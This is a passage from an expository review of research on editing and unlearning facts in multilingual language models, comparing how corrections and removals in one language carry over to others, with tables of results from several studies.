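Verma and colleagues trained three kinds of predictor to estimate, from the English change, the additional change needed for another language. At layer 20, the best of them explained less than 4% of the variation in what German needed and about 1% for Hindi and Urdu. A predictor that also used the keys or the text of the question might do better.

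However, the size of the gap is only a rough guide to whether an edit works. In the table, the gap for Urdu grew while its success rate rose by more than 12 points, and the gap for German shrank while its success rate fell. Across facts and layers, the gap correlated only weakly (between 0.11 and 0.22) with how much worse an edit in English worked than one in the tested language. One likely reason is that a native edit finds just one of many possible changes that would produce the new answer, so a German question may get that answer without reaching the exact point the native edit found.

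### One fact, two answers

Most datasets for testing edits are written first in English, so the people and places in them are often obscure to speakers of other languages. Hu, Zhou and Xiao (2026) started with Chinese for *CLM-Bench*. They had a language model draft 1,010 items on subjects such as Chinese literature and history, each with a false answer to write into the model being edited. They then checked the items by hand and matched them with English versions.

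They edited about 1,000 facts at once and scored the answers by how many tokens matched the new answer. For Llama3-8B, the scores were:

| Method | Language of the edits | Score in Chinese | Score in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | Chinese | 63.2% | 19.6% |
| MEMIT | English | 44.4% | 75.5% |
| MEMIT | Both | 63.2% | 72.7% |
| PMET | Chinese | 41.8% | 19.5% |
| PMET | English | 43.2% | 19.6% |

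MEMIT's edits seem to have barely carried over between English and Chinese in either direction, even though English edits led to higher scores in Chinese than Chinese edits did in English. PMET, a related method, scored about the same whichever language the researchers edited, so its edits evidently failed. Its scores of 42 to 43% in Chinese and just under 20% in English are therefore probably close to what the model gets without a successful edit, because a wrong answer can still share some tokens with the new one. Compared with those scores, MEMIT's English edits added a point or two in Chinese, and its Chinese edits added nothing in English.

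In batches of 100, edits made in Chinese scored 74.4% when tested in Chinese and 18.8% when tested in English, so the number of edits doesn't explain the gap. Qwen2-7B, which was trained on far more Chinese than Llama was, showed much the same pattern.

Hu and colleagues also edited the model with a different new answer to the same question in each language. It then gave one answer in Chinese and the other in English, as Arjun might with his aunt and his colleague. When they wrote the same fact in both languages, each edit worked about as well as it had alone. The simplest precaution for an engineer correcting the Holmen story is therefore to make the correction in Hindi as well as in English.

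Editing a model in many languages, one after another, can damage the earlier edits. Sun, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Negative Interference in Multilingual Sequential Knowledge Editing through Null-Space Constraints*, propose a method called LangEdit to prevent this. Before it writes a batch of Chinese edits, for example, it removes any part of the change that would act on the keys of the English edits already in place. They tested it with up to 2,400 edits in six languages. Compared with existing methods, it improved editing accuracy by up to 2.2 percentage points and performance on general multilingual tasks by up to 5.65.

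LangEdit is designed to keep languages apart, so it doesn't help an English edit reach Chinese. The survey *Editing Across Languages* (Durrani, Mousi and Dalvi, 2025) describes this as a general trade-off, in which methods that spread edits more to other languages also tend to disturb more unrelated knowledge.

### Which languages an edit reaches

Durrani and colleagues found that similarity between languages was the strongest predictor of whether an edit transfers. An English edit transfers more easily to Spanish or German than to Chinese or Arabic. English edits also generally transfer better than edits in other languages, probably because English makes up so much of the training text. No method they surveyed was reliable for every pair of languages.

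They treat writing systems as a secondary factor. Most of these comparisons make that hard to judge, because English shares both script and ancestry with German and neither with Arabic. Hindi and Urdu are a better test because they have nearly the same grammar and everyday vocabulary but different scripts. In the experiments by Verma and colleagues, a ROME edit in Hindi roughly doubled the odds of the new answer in Hindi but raised them by only 7% in Urdu. A German edit multiplied the odds by 3.7 in German and by 2.4 in English. For ROME at least, a shared script seems to matter more than shared grammar, as it did for recalling facts across languages.

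One plausible reason is that a name written in another script is split into different tokens. ROME ties its change to the key at the end of the subject's name, and different tokens may produce a different key. Durrani and colleagues cite evidence that edits are more likely to spread when the subject's embeddings are similar in the two languages.

### Methods that carry edits further

The highest transfer scores come from systems that don't write each new fact into the weights. In *Edit Once, Update Everywhere*, Wu, Ding and colleagues (2025) trained a model to use a correction stated in one language when answering a question in another. A second round of training taught it to prefer answers in the language of the question. The weights change only during this training, which teaches a general skill. After that, the system keeps corrections in an external store and adds the relevant one to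 the model's input when a question comes in.

With English corrections and Chinese questions, the method scored 94.8 out of 100 on Llama2-chat-7B, and ROME scored 49.9. The scoring gives partial credit. Across 11 languages other than English, the method averaged about 89 and ROME about 52. In Thai, the method scored 89.7 and ROME 35.4. ROME's Chinese score probably overstates its success, because a simple form of fine-tuning that had barely managed to edit the English answers scored 51.8.

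*CLICKER* (Jiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) corrects a model's answers without changing its weights. The system searches a list of corrections for one that matches the question, in whatever language the user asks it. If the match is close enough, the system adds the correction and some worked examples to the prompt. A final step makes sure the answer is in the user's language. For English corrections tested in German, French, Japanese and Chinese, the system produced exactly the right answer 84.5% of the time with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 94.5% with GPT-4o-mini.

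Deciding whether a correction applies turned out to be the most important part. Suppose a made-up correction changes the official language of the United Nations to Indonesian. A similar question about the official language of South Africa should still get the same answer as before. ReMaKE, an earlier retrieval system, scored 82.0% at delivering corrections with Qwen, nearly as high as CLICKER, but it kept the proper answer to only 12.8% of such similar questions, compared with 99.8% for CLICKER.

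Prompting works in many more languages than these, though not equally well. In *BMIKE-53*, Nie, Shao and colleagues tested it in 53 languages and found that the results depended heavily on model size and on the examples in the prompt. *BabelEdits* describes a compromise between prompting and editing weights. The method trains a small add-on module for each person or thing and switches it on whenever one of that subject's names appears in any of the languages covered. It carried edits across languages better than earlier methods and did less damage to the model's other abilities.

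These systems work because they need the model only to understand an English sentence while answering in Hindi, which large models do well. Unlike ROME, they don't need the English and Hindi names to have similar keys. But the old fact stays in the weights, so anyone who runs the model without the list of corrections, or asks a question that the search fails to match, can still get the old answer. This may be acceptable when updating the name of a prime minister, but it would not satisfy noyb's complaint about Holmen.

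### Does a failed edit show separate storage?

One possible explanation for an edit in one language not reaching another is that the model stores the fact separately in each. *MLaKE* (2025) attributes poor transfer to models' using "distinct parameters" for different languages. Hu and colleagues conclude that multilingual knowledge sits in separate parts of the model's vector space, partly because they found that the changes made by Chinese and English edits are nearly at right angles to each other.

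The main objection, from 2023 work by Peter Hase and colleagues, is that the best place to edit a fact need not be the place where the model stores it. If so, a successful edit may leave the stored fact as it was and add a signal that outweighs it. Suppose a model stores the Holmen story once, at layer 25, and uses that record for both English and Hindi questions. An engineer edits layer 20, but the edit responds only to the English key. The new signal is added to the English question, while the Hindi question passes through layer 20 almost unchanged. The model then retrieves the old story for the Hindi question, so the edit fails to transfer even though both languages share one record.

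Verma and colleagues partly address this. For each of 82 facts, they measured the sideways part of the gap, ‖*r*⊥‖ / ‖*r*(en)‖, at seven layers from 4 to 28 and kept the smallest value. This test is generous because an engineer who edits only in English couldn't know which layer to choose.

| Language | At layer 20 | At the best layer for each fact |
|---|---|---|
| German | 0.864 | 0.774 |
| Hindi | 0.895 | 0.801 |
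| Urdu | 0.872 | 0.775 |
| Chinese | 0.933 | 0.795 |

The mismatch shrank but remained large, so a single badly chosen layer can't explain it. Some of the improvement is probably luck, since the smallest of seven noisy measurements tends to be low. The best layer also varied widely. For Hindi it ranged from 4 to 24, and no layer was best for more than 27 of the 82 facts.

But the test answers only part of the objection. It identifies the layer where English and Hindi edits are most alike, which may not be the layer that stores the fact. It also examines only one feed-forward block at a time, so none of the seven measurements would find a fact that is stored across several layers or depends partly on attention.

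A second experiment by the same group makes it harder still to treat the mismatch as a sign of separate records. For 21 facts, they compared an English edit with the edit that a differently worded English question would need:

| Version of the fact | Sideways part |
|---|---|
| English, reworded | 0.718 |
| English, with subject and answer swapped | 0.829 |
| German | 0.826 |
| Urdu | 0.920 |
| Hindi | 0.941 |
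| Chinese | 1.031 |

A large sideways part doesn't show that the model keeps a separate record for German. The German sentence is no further from the original than an English sentence that states the same fact in reverse, such as "Paris is the capital of France" instead of "The capital of France is Paris". By the same reasoning, the model would need a separate record for each English wording, but edits usually still work when the question is reworded. In tests by Wu and colleagues, which used a different model, ROME scored 84.7 on reworded English questions.

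Transfer can also depend on the editing method. When Verma and colleagues used AlphaEdit to edit Llama in Hindi, the odds of the new answer were multiplied by 2.3 in Hindi and 2.0 in Urdu. ROME's Hindi edits had barely affected Urdu with the same model and facts, so ROME's failure can't by itself show that the model keeps separate records for Hindi and Urdu. But AlphaEdit's Hindi edits also raised the odds by about half in Chinese, so some of its effect could be a general disturbance that weakened the old answers in every language.

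Other evidence suggests some sharing between languages. Zhang, Liang and colleagues found that the same fact in different languages generally activates a shared set of neurons (*Multilingual Knowledge Editing with Language-Agnostic Factual Neurons*). The right angles that Hu and colleagues report are weaker evidence than they seem, because two unrelated vectors with thousands of numbers are almost always nearly perpendicular. The averages from Verma and colleagues imply angles of roughly 63 degrees between English and German edits and 73 degrees between English and Chinese ones, so these edits overlap more than they would by chance.

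Still, rewording can't account for everything. On the same 21 facts, moving from English to Hindi, Urdu or Chinese increased the sideways part by an average of 0.25 more than an English paraphrase did, so changing the language also changes what an edit has to do. The model may keep a separate record in the other language, or questions in that language may reach the same record by a different route. ROME's formula would give a large mismatch in either case.

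## Whether removing a fact in one language removes it in all

Unlearning is meant to remove information from a model's weights, such as the false story about Arve Hjalmar Holmen, which an edit may leave there. Unlearning a fact in one language often makes the model less able to answer questions about it in others, especially those with the same script. In languages with a different script, the model can usually still give most of the answers. Even when a model can no longer answer, the information may remain in its weights, and the most demanding test so far suggests that much of it does.

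### Training a model to forget

An engineer who wants a model to unlearn something starts with two collections of questions and answers. The forget set contains what the model should lose, such as the story of Holmen's supposed crimes. The retain set contains similar material that should survive, such as facts about other Norwegians. Further training then minimises a sum of two terms:

*J* = *J*(forget) + *λ J*(retain)

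The first term falls as the model stops giving the unwanted answers, and the second rises if its other answers change. The number *λ* sets the balance between them. To make the model unlearn in several languages at once, the engineer averages *J* over those languages.

According to *Thesis Proposal* (Bronec and Helcl, 2026), most current unlearning methods build on gradient ascent. Ordinary training raises the probability *p* of the right answer, whereas gradient ascent lowers it on the forget set, the examples to be forgotten, by minimising log *p*. But log *p* has no lowest value, and it drops by another 2.3 every time *p* falls to a tenth of what it was. Training therefore keeps lowering *p* long after the answer has become vanishingly unlikely, which can wreck the rest of the model.

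Preference-based methods are gentler. In negative preference optimisation (NPO), the first term is

*J*(forget) = (2/*β*) log[1 + (*p*/*p*₀)^*β*]

where *p*₀ is the answer's probability under a fixed reference model and *β* is a constant. With *β* = 1, the term falls from 1.39 to 0.19 as *p* drops from *p*₀ to a tenth of it. After that it can fall by only another 0.19, however unlikely the answer becomes, so the pressure fades.

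Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model to prefer a refusal, such as "I'm not familiar with that topic", over the true answer to each question in the forget set. Bronec and Helcl doubt that this counts as removal when the target is personal information, because a model that refuses to discuss a particular person still has to contain information identifying that person. They think refusals may be appropriate for hazardous knowledge that a model could derive from ordinary biology or chemistry.

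### Invented authors in five languages

*Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2026) is the most systematic study of how unlearning spreads between languages. It uses TOFU, a standard test with 20 questions and answers about each of 200 invented authors. Since these authors don't exist, a model is very unlikely to have read about them before the experiment.

The researchers translated the questions from English into Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish. They taught Qwen2.5-7B about all the authors in one language, made it unlearn two of them in the same language or a different one, and then asked it about those two in all five languages. Their main unlearning method was DPO, and they repeated the unlearning with five different selections of authors.

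To score an answer, a second model compared it with the correct one. *E*₁ and *E*₂ are the estimated probabilities that each answer implies the other, *C* is the probability that they contradict each other, and *N* is the probability that neither is the case. The score is

*S* = ½(*E*₁ + *E*₂)(1 − *C*)(1 − *N*)

multiplied here by 100. An answer scores highly only if it means the same as the correct one, whatever words it uses. Human checkers agreed with these judgements in 89% of cases. A common measure of word overlap agreed with the checkers in only 62 to 68%.

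The clearest results come from asking in the language in which the model had learned the facts. The table gives the change in score after unlearning in each language:

| Learned and asked in | Score before | Unlearned in English | Chinese | German | Russian | Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 93 | −90 | −7 | −17 | −13 | −16 |
| Chinese | 82 | 0 | −77 | +2 | +2 | +6 |
| German | 90 | −41 | −3 | −86 | −10 | −8 |
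| Russian | 95 | −10 | −6 | −11 | −90 | −3 |
| Turkish | 99 | −55 | −17 | −29 | −16 | −95 |

Unlearning worked well within the language it was done in, but its effect on other languages ranged from no drop to a loss of more than half the score. Some of the small drops may not be real. The 7-point fall in English after unlearning in Chinese has a margin of error of 9 points, and the 16-point fall after unlearning in Turkish has a margin of 13.

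Xiang and colleagues also tested the model in languages other than the one it had learned the facts in. Those results are much harder to interpret because the facts had barely transferred between languages. Scores before unlearning were only between 4 and 16, so they could not fall far. When the model had learned the facts in English, unlearning in English lowered its Turkish score by only 4 points, but that score had started at 10.

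### When the model knows the facts in every language

A further experiment avoids this problem. The researchers taught one model the facts in all five languages, so that every score started at 92 or more:

| Unlearned in | English | Chinese | German | Russian | Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (score before) | 95 | 100 | 95 | 97 | 92 |
| English | −88 | −8 | −45 | −19 | −49 |
| Chinese | −11 | −90 | −13 | −18 | −13 |
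| German | −39 | −8 | −84 | −21 | −28 |
| Russian | −13 | −7 | −13 | −85 | −11 |
| Turkish | −32 | −5 | −30 | −11 | −87 |
| English, German, Turkish | −94 | −58 | −94 | −63 | −89 |
| English, Chinese, Russian | −94 | −99 | −84 | −97 | −75 |

English, German and Turkish all use the Latin alphabet, and unlearning in one of them lowered scores in the other two by 28 to 49 points. For all other pairs of languages, the effect was at most 21 points. Turkish is unrelated to English and German, so script seems to matter more than ancestry, as it did for recalling and editing facts. Xiang and colleagues conclude that ancestry matters too. Unlearning in English affected Russian, a distant relative, more than Chinese, but the margins of error overlap.

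An engineer who makes a model unlearn the Holmen story only in English should therefore expect most of it to survive in a language such as Hindi. In this experiment, unlearning in English lowered the model's score from 97 to 78 in Russian and from 100 to 92 in Chinese. Unlearning in three languages lowered scores in the remaining two much further, but the model still scored 42 in Chinese after unlearning in English, German and Turkish.

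A single run with Google's Gemma2-9B gave a similar pattern with larger effects. Unlearning in English removed 70 of 97 points in German and 76 of 82 in Turkish, but only 11 of 90 in Chinese. Qwen's heavy training in Chinese can't fully explain why its Chinese answers survived, since Gemma's did too.

### Questions the model understood but couldn't answer

In the first table, the model that had learned the facts in Turkish scored only 11 when asked about them in English, yet unlearning them in English cut its Turkish score by 55 points. This looks paradoxical because the model could hardly state the facts in English.

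Xiang and colleagues suspected that the model had been able to find the facts when asked in English and had trouble only with answering in English. To check, they tested the models from before any unlearning, asking questions in one language and telling the model to answer in the language in which it had learned the facts. This raised the score for German questions about facts learned in English by 61 points, from 11 to about 72. The score for English questions about facts learned in Turkish rose by 33 points, so the model could use an English question to find the Turkish answer considerably more often than its original score of 11 suggested.

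If a model uses some of the same machinery to reach a fact in two languages, unlearning in one language can disrupt that machinery for both. Across the 20 language pairs, larger gains tended to go with more transfer of unlearning (*r* = 0.50), but this correlation accounts for only a quarter of the variation. The largest gain was for German questions about English facts, yet unlearning in German lowered the score for English answers by just 17 points.

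As with edits, names may explain some of the rest. Training a model to refuse questions about Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, one of the invented authors, could partly attach the refusal to the tokens of his name. The refusal would then carry over to other languages where those tokens appear, mainly ones with the same script, even if the model stored a separate record of him for each language.

### Suppression in the late layers

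Xiang and colleagues compared the model's hidden states at the end of each question before and after unlearning. For about the first two-thirds of the layers, the states were nearly identical, although they differed somewhat more for Chinese than for the other languages. They diverged sharply only in the late layers. In the three-stage picture, the late layers turn meaning into words, so the model seemed to process the question much as before and then fail to produce the answer.

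A model that had lost the facts about these authors should also resemble the original Qwen, which was never trained on them. But the unlearned model's hidden states were about as far from the original's as they had been before the unlearning.

The researchers point out that similar hidden states don't prove that a model is still retrieving the same facts. Suppression would also be unsurprising with DPO, since it trains the model to refuse, but they found much the same patterns of transfer with gradient ascent and NPO, which don't.

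About half of the supposedly removed knowledge in Qwen, and about 90% in Gemma, could be recovered. This is the strongest evidence that the facts were suppressed rather than erased, because they could not have been recovered from weights that no longer contained them.

The researchers had added these facts to a finished model shortly before. A fact that a model learned during its original training, perhaps from many pages, may be easier or harder to remove, and the study can't show which.

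### Unlearning in the middle layers

If ordinary unlearning fails because it acts on layers too late in the model, one remedy is to change the middle layers, where languages share meaning. Li, Chandrasekaran and Yu (2026) propose a method for this, called MUTE, in *Layer-Targeted Multilingual Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Models*. They report that it removes knowledge instead of merely suppressing it, including in languages not used for the unlearning.

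MUTE first looks for layers in which translated questions have similar hidden states and in which sentences don't cluster by language. In Llama-3.1-8B, these were layers 8 to 23 of 32. It then changes the weights of just one layer. In the main experiment, Li and colleagues used a method called RMU, which scrambles the hidden states of unwanted material. If *h* is the hidden state at the chosen layer, *h*₀ the hidden state before unlearning, *u* a fixed random vector and *c* a constant, RMU minimises

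‖*h*(forget) − *u*‖² + *c* ‖*h*(retain) − *h*₀(retain)‖²

The first part pushes questions from the forget set towards meaningless noise, and the second keeps everything else where it was.

As a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, the researchers used high school chemistry questions. History and law formed the retain set. They taught Llama the answers in seven languages and unlearned the chemistry in English, Spanish and Portuguese. They then tested it in those three and in German, French, Hindi and Italian. The averages over all seven languages were:

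| Layer changed | Chemistry | History and law |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 59% |
| 2 | 1% | 22% |
| 9 | 1% | 55% |
| 16 | 0% | 57% |
| 30 | 74% | 59% |

Changing an early layer destroyed the chemistry answers but also most other answers in the languages left out of the unlearning. In German, the history and law score fell from 58% to 1%. Changing a late layer did almost nothing. Changing a middle layer removed the chemistry answers in all seven languages with little damage to other answers. The result was almost the same when the unlearning used German, French and Italian instead.

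Ordinary unlearning did worse in the same setting. Gradient ascent on English questions, with every layer free to change, lowered the English chemistry score from 86% to 28% and the other languages' scores by 16 to 31 points. Gradient ascent on Hindi questions lowered the Hindi score from 64% to 2% and left the other languages' scores unchanged.

The results for Qwen-2.5-7B are less tidy. The selection rule picked layer 19, where unlearning reduced the chemistry score from an average of about 43% to 16%. Li and colleagues also tried layer 12, which the rule had excluded. The chemistry score there fell to about 2%, and the history and law score was only 1.5 points lower than at layer 19. Unlearning in the middle of the model may well be a good idea, but this result counts against their way of choosing the layer.

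### Is the chemistry gone?

Li and colleagues base their claim of removal on the share of correct answers and on the logit lens, which they used to look for the right answer in the hidden states. The average probability that the logit lens assigned to the right English answer fell from 29% to 1.5% after unlearning at layer 9, with similar drops in the other languages.

After unlearning, Llama got 2% of the chemistry questions right, when guessing among four options would get about 25%. Before the researchers taught it the questions, it had answered 12% correctly in English, and the right answers had a probability of 23% under the logit lens. If unlearning had only removed what the model was taught, its results should have returned to about those levels. They fell well below them, so the model probably no longer gives a valid answer to most chemistry questions.

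RMU replaces the hidden state with noise, so we would expect the logit lens to find no answer there. That doesn't show that the chemistry has left the weights. MUTE changed only one of the model's 32 layers. The researchers had taught the model the chemistry by adjusting weights throughout the network, and whatever that training changed in the other 31 layers is still there.

The two studies also removed different kinds of thing, which makes them difficult to compare:

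| | Xiang and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What they removed | Facts about two invented authors | A school subject |
| What they kept | Facts about other invented authors | History and law |
| Weights free to change | All | One layer |
| Test of hidden states | Comparison before and after | Search for the right answer |
| Attempt to recover the knowledge | Yes, largely successful | None |

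A model can distinguish a chemistry question from a history question by its topic, which it probably represents in much the same way in every language. It could therefore learn to scramble anything about chemistry without losing any chemical facts, and the scrambling would work in German and Hindi too. Separating two invented authors from 198 others requires a finer distinction. The Holmen story requires an even finer one, because the model should forget the murders but may need to keep true facts about the same man.

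MUTE offers good evidence that a change in the middle layers can stop a model from using knowledge in many languages at once, but only weak evidence that the change erases the knowledge. The natural next step would be a recovery test like the one that the unlearned Qwen and Gemma failed.

### Ten languages, with and without a shared script

Dehghanpour Farashah, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Amnesia*, used the invented authors with a wider range of languages: English, French, Arabic, Japanese, Russian, Farsi, Korean, Hindi, Hebrew and Indonesian. They taught Aya-Expanse 8B, a multilingual model, the facts in all ten, so again the scores did not start near zero. Then they made the model unlearn the facts about two of the invented authors in one language at a time.

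Instead of scoring the model's answers, they measured how probable it found the correct one. For an answer *a* of |*a*| tokens to a question *q*, they used

*P*(*a* | *q*)^(1/|*a*|)

which is a kind of average probability per token and keeps long answers from looking less likely simply because they are long. They divided the value after unlearning by the value before, so 1 means no effect and 0 means complete loss.

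Unlearning mostly affected the language it was done in, but it sometimes had a large effect on another language. Unlearning in Russian lowered the ratio in English to 0.20, and unlearning in English lowered the ratio in Russian to 0.38. Unlearning in Farsi lowered the ratio in Arabic to 0.31, but unlearning in Arabic barely changed the ratio in Farsi. Three methods produced similar patterns.

The researchers compared these results with three measures of how different the languages are. Similarity of grammar predicted transfer best, ahead of similarity in which sounds the languages use and in how they combine them. Its correlations with transfer were between 0.35 and 0.40, so it accounts for at most 16% of the variation. The measures didn't include script, but the strong effects between Russian and English show that different scripts don't always stop unlearning from spreading, despite the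 pattern that Xiang and colleagues found in Qwen.

Some of what looks like transferred forgetting may be damage, because the probability of the right answer falls both when a model loses one fact and when it can no longer finish a sentence. For example, the invented author Al-Kuwaiti had supposedly won the Prix Goncourt, a French literary prize. After unlearning in English, the model made up a different prize when asked in English but still gave the right one in French. After unlearning in French, it lost the answer in both languages, but its French answer was a repeated fragment of his name.

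Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues also tried to remove national stereotypes. They gave the model multiple-choice questions, such as where a "wealthy" person comes from. The options were a stereotyped nationality, three other nationalities or places, and "Unknown". After they trained the model in English to choose "Unknown", it chose stereotyped answers much less often in all ten languages.

This broad transfer is encouraging for anyone who wants to change a model's behaviour, but it is weaker evidence about removing facts. The training taught the model a habit of giving neutral answers to every question of this type, and the researchers had to add a safeguard to stop it from doing the same with unrelated questions. A model could acquire this habit in every language and still keep all the associations behind the stereotypes.

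### A shared part and a part for each language

Studies of hidden states can only suggest where the knowledge is. In *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models*, Lizzo and Heck (2026) looked for it directly in the weights. Their method, UNLEARN, finds the directions of change in the weights that matter for a set of facts and removes them. They can apply it to each language separately and compare the results.

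Suppose learning a fact in English changes three weights by (3, 1, 0), and learning it in Hindi changes them by (3, 0, 1). The shared part is (3, 0, 0), which leaves (0, 1, 0) for English and (0, 0, 1) for Hindi.

When Lizzo and Heck removed the shared part, the model lost the facts in every language but otherwise worked about as well as before. When they removed the part specific to one language, it lost the facts only in that language. They conclude that the facts are stored mainly in the shared part, with a smaller component specific to each language.

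The experiment shows that an answer depends on both parts, because removing either one loses it. It is weaker evidence that either part stores the fact, since removing a part that only helps retrieve the fact would also lose the answer. The shared part could store the facts and the Hindi part could retrieve them for Hindi questions, which would fit the other evidence well. But the shared part could instead do something that every question about these authors requires, such as recognising that the question is about one of them. Lizzo and Heck did not test whether the facts could be recovered afterwards.

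Lizzo and Heck also compared UNLEARN with six other methods. They tested statistically whether the unlearned model's answers differed from a reference model's, with a *p*-value above 0.1 counting as a pass. They call the reference "the original model", but TOFU defines it as a model that never learned the facts, and a high *p*-value means success only under that definition. A pass means that the test found no clear difference, which is weaker than showing that there is none.

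None of the other methods passed between English and Spanish in any of three multilingual models, in either direction. UNLEARN passed every time, but it is the researchers' own method, so an independent comparison would be valuable. With Aya-23, unlearning in English gave these results:

| Asked in | *p*-value | Pass |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.315 | Yes |
| Spanish | 0.248 | Yes |
| Italian | 0.263 | Yes |
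| Hindi, Devanagari script | 0.040 | No |
| Hindi, Latin script | 0.149 | Yes |
| Chinese, Chinese script | 0.046 | No |
| Chinese, Latin script | 0.153 | Yes |

The two versions of Hindi have the same words and grammar and differ only in script, yet the English unlearning carried over to only one of them. This is the clearest evidence that script itself matters for unlearning. It is also slightly alarming for Holmen, because an engineer who tested the model's Hindi with questions typed in Latin letters could wrongly conclude that the story was gone.

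Unlearning in all the languages but one always improved forgetting in the language left out, much as combining three languages did in Qwen.

### Scores that follow a fact across languages

These results are usually reported as one score per language, which can hide whether a false claim is still available in another language, and that is what matters most to the person it is about. Suppose two models have each been through unlearning for the same two false claims about someone. The first model no longer outputs one claim in either English or Hindi, but still outputs the other in both. The second still outputs the first claim in Hindi and the second claim in English. Both models get the same scores because each has lost half of the claims in each language, but only the first has made a claim unavailable in both languages.

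Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Beyond Language*, propose two measures of unlearning meant to account for how information is spread across languages. The Knowledge Separability Score (KSS) measures the overall quality of unlearning across several languages. The Knowledge Persistence Score (KPS) measures how consistently unlearning has removed the same information from both languages in a pair.

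Common measures would also make the existing studies easier to compare. Bronec and Helcl describe research on unlearning across languages as fragmented, because groups use different data and scores. One group might report that unlearning spreads to other languages and another that it doesn't, only because the first counted lost answers and the second measured changes in probability. Even perfect KSS and KPS scores would only show how a model responds to the questions asked, so neither measure could replace a recovery test.

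### Confining knowledge during training

All of these methods search for knowledge after training has spread it through the model. Developers can instead decide in advance where it will go. In *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), Igor Shilov and colleagues did this with a method they call selective gradient masking. They set aside some of a model's weights for material they planned to remove, and training text labeled as such could change only those weights. After training, they deleted those weights, which ideally removed the knowledge too.

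Shilov and colleagues first tested their method on a small model trained on simple stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the knowledge to remove. Filtering out the Spanish stories before training is an alternative, but the model still learns from any that the filter misses. When some of the labels were wrong, their method gave a better balance between losing Spanish and keeping English than filtering did. This is probably because once the weights reserved for Spanish have begun to handle it, they also handle much of the unlabelled Spanish, so the rest of the model learns less from it.

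A second experiment removed knowledge of biology from a model trained on the English Wikipedia. Restoring it took seven times as many steps of further training as after RMU, the scrambling method that MUTE adapts. Slow relearning is better evidence of erasure than a wrong answer or an empty logit-lens reading, although it is a matter of degree.

The two-language experiment, however, removed a language, and a model can lose a language without losing facts, as the French nun with aphasia did on her bad days. Anything in both the English and the Spanish stories would still be available in English. To remove one fact from every language, a developer would have to label the texts that state it in all of them, or label only the English ones and hope that what the model learns from the others also ends up in the reserved weights. Labelling only the English texts seems unlikely to work, at least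 for languages with different scripts, because the small bilingual models that Gaber and colleagues trained shared so few facts between languages.

The method also requires knowing before training what someone will later want removed. That is realistic for a field such as the biology of dangerous viruses, but nobody could have reserved weights for a false story about Arve Hjalmar Holmen, because nobody knew the model would produce it.

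## Which comparisons between people and models hold

An engineer who corrects the Holmen story only in English is relying on an argument that starts with bilingual people and ends with a model's weights. It has four premises:

1. Bilingual people use the same concepts in both of their languages.
2. Multilingual models have a shared meaning space.
3. A model with a shared meaning space keeps a single record of each fact.
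4. Someone who changes that record in one language changes it for all of them.

### Where the argument breaks

The premise that bilingual people have one set of concepts for both languages is sound for most word meanings, and best supported for concrete nouns. But the Holmen story is a claim about one man, not a word meaning. Having one concept of a murderer in two languages doesn't show whether a person has one record or several of who committed a murder. Schrauf and Rubin's work with older immigrants suggests that a person with one set of concepts may still keep some memories in the words of one language.

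This premise is also less necessary than it seems. Researchers can test whether models have a shared meaning space by looking for it directly, as Brinkmann and colleagues did for grammar. The premise mainly makes the rest of the argument sound natural.

Mathewson (2026), in *Universal Conceptual Structure in Neural Translation*, looked for a shared space in NLLB-200, a translation model from Meta, using words for 101 basic concepts in 135 languages. The analysis treats the model's vector for concept *c* in language *ℓ* as a sum:

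*e*(*c*, *ℓ*) = *m* + *μ*(*c*) + *s*(*ℓ*) + *ε*(*c*, *ℓ*)

Here *m* is the average of all the vectors, *μ*(*c*) is the concept's contribution, *s*(*ℓ*) is the language's contribution, and *ε* is the remainder. When the model processed each word on its own, the concept accounted for 44.7% of the variation, the language for 25.7% and the remainder for 29.6%. Some of the remainder had a pattern. A language that shifted "man" in some direction tended to shift "woman" in a similar one, which resembles the shifts between English and Chinese that Chen found in the brain.

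At first, different concepts were on average only 1.15 times as far apart as versions of the same concept in different languages. After Mathewson subtracted each language's average, the ratio rose to 2.46, and to 2.60 for pairs of languages with different scripts. So this model does have a shared space, but it was trained by matching sentences across languages, which is an unusually direct way to produce one.

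The argument fails because a shared space makes a single record possible but not necessary. The separate English and German models that Zhou and colleagues studied have similar hidden states but no shared record. When Gaber and colleagues made a single model's hidden states more similar in English and Arabic, facts still barely transferred between the two languages. Fierro and colleagues found some evidence of a shared route to facts, but its last step still depended on the language.

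The premise about changing the record also fails. Even if a model has only one record, an edit may attach the new answer to the English spelling of a name, so a question in Hindi still gets the old answer. Verma and colleagues caution that the failures they measured don't rule out shared multilingual representations. An edit that changes only the English answer therefore shows that the engineer's conclusion is wrong, but not which premise is false.

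A weaker expectation still holds, which is that an English edit will often carry over to languages that write the subject's name with the same tokens. Shared concepts don't explain this pattern, since "murderer" means much the same in Hindi as in German.

### Which type of bilingual is ChatGPT?

Some researchers have applied the tasks and categories of bilingual psychology to language models. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Don't Trust ChatGPT when your Question is not in English*, tried to classify GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT, as compound, coordinate or subordinate. They expected a compound model to do equally well in every language, a coordinate model to reason differently in each, and a subordinate model to translate everything into English and back.

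On 50 factual questions, GPT-3.5 scored 96% in English and French, 80% in Japanese and 68% in Chinese. On 50 common-sense questions, it scored 68% in English and between 48% and 58% in five other languages. Of the 250 job application letters it wrote in Chinese, fewer than 1% ended with the proper Chinese closing, and 54% ended with a literal translation of "Sincerely".

In one test, Zhang and colleagues used the English word "bat", for which Chinese has separate words for the animal and the club. When they asked in Chinese for a famous brand of baseball bat but used the word for the animal, ChatGPT answered as if the word were correct. When they used the word for "tiger" instead, it replied that the question made no sense. They concluded that the model was largely subordinate, with some coordinate behaviour.

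The bat test is clever, but it is only one question, and the model could have learned the same confusion from bad translations on the web. The accuracy scores are weaker evidence, because a model with a single store would also do worse in Chinese if it often misread the question or failed to recognise a name in Chinese characters. The group itself suggests that script matters for the factual questions.

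A model doesn't have to be one type, either. Claude 3.5 Haiku looked compound when it used many of the same features to find the opposite of "small" in three languages. The small models that Gaber and colleagues trained learned about a bicycle company almost separately in each language, which looks coordinate.

### Words that look alike

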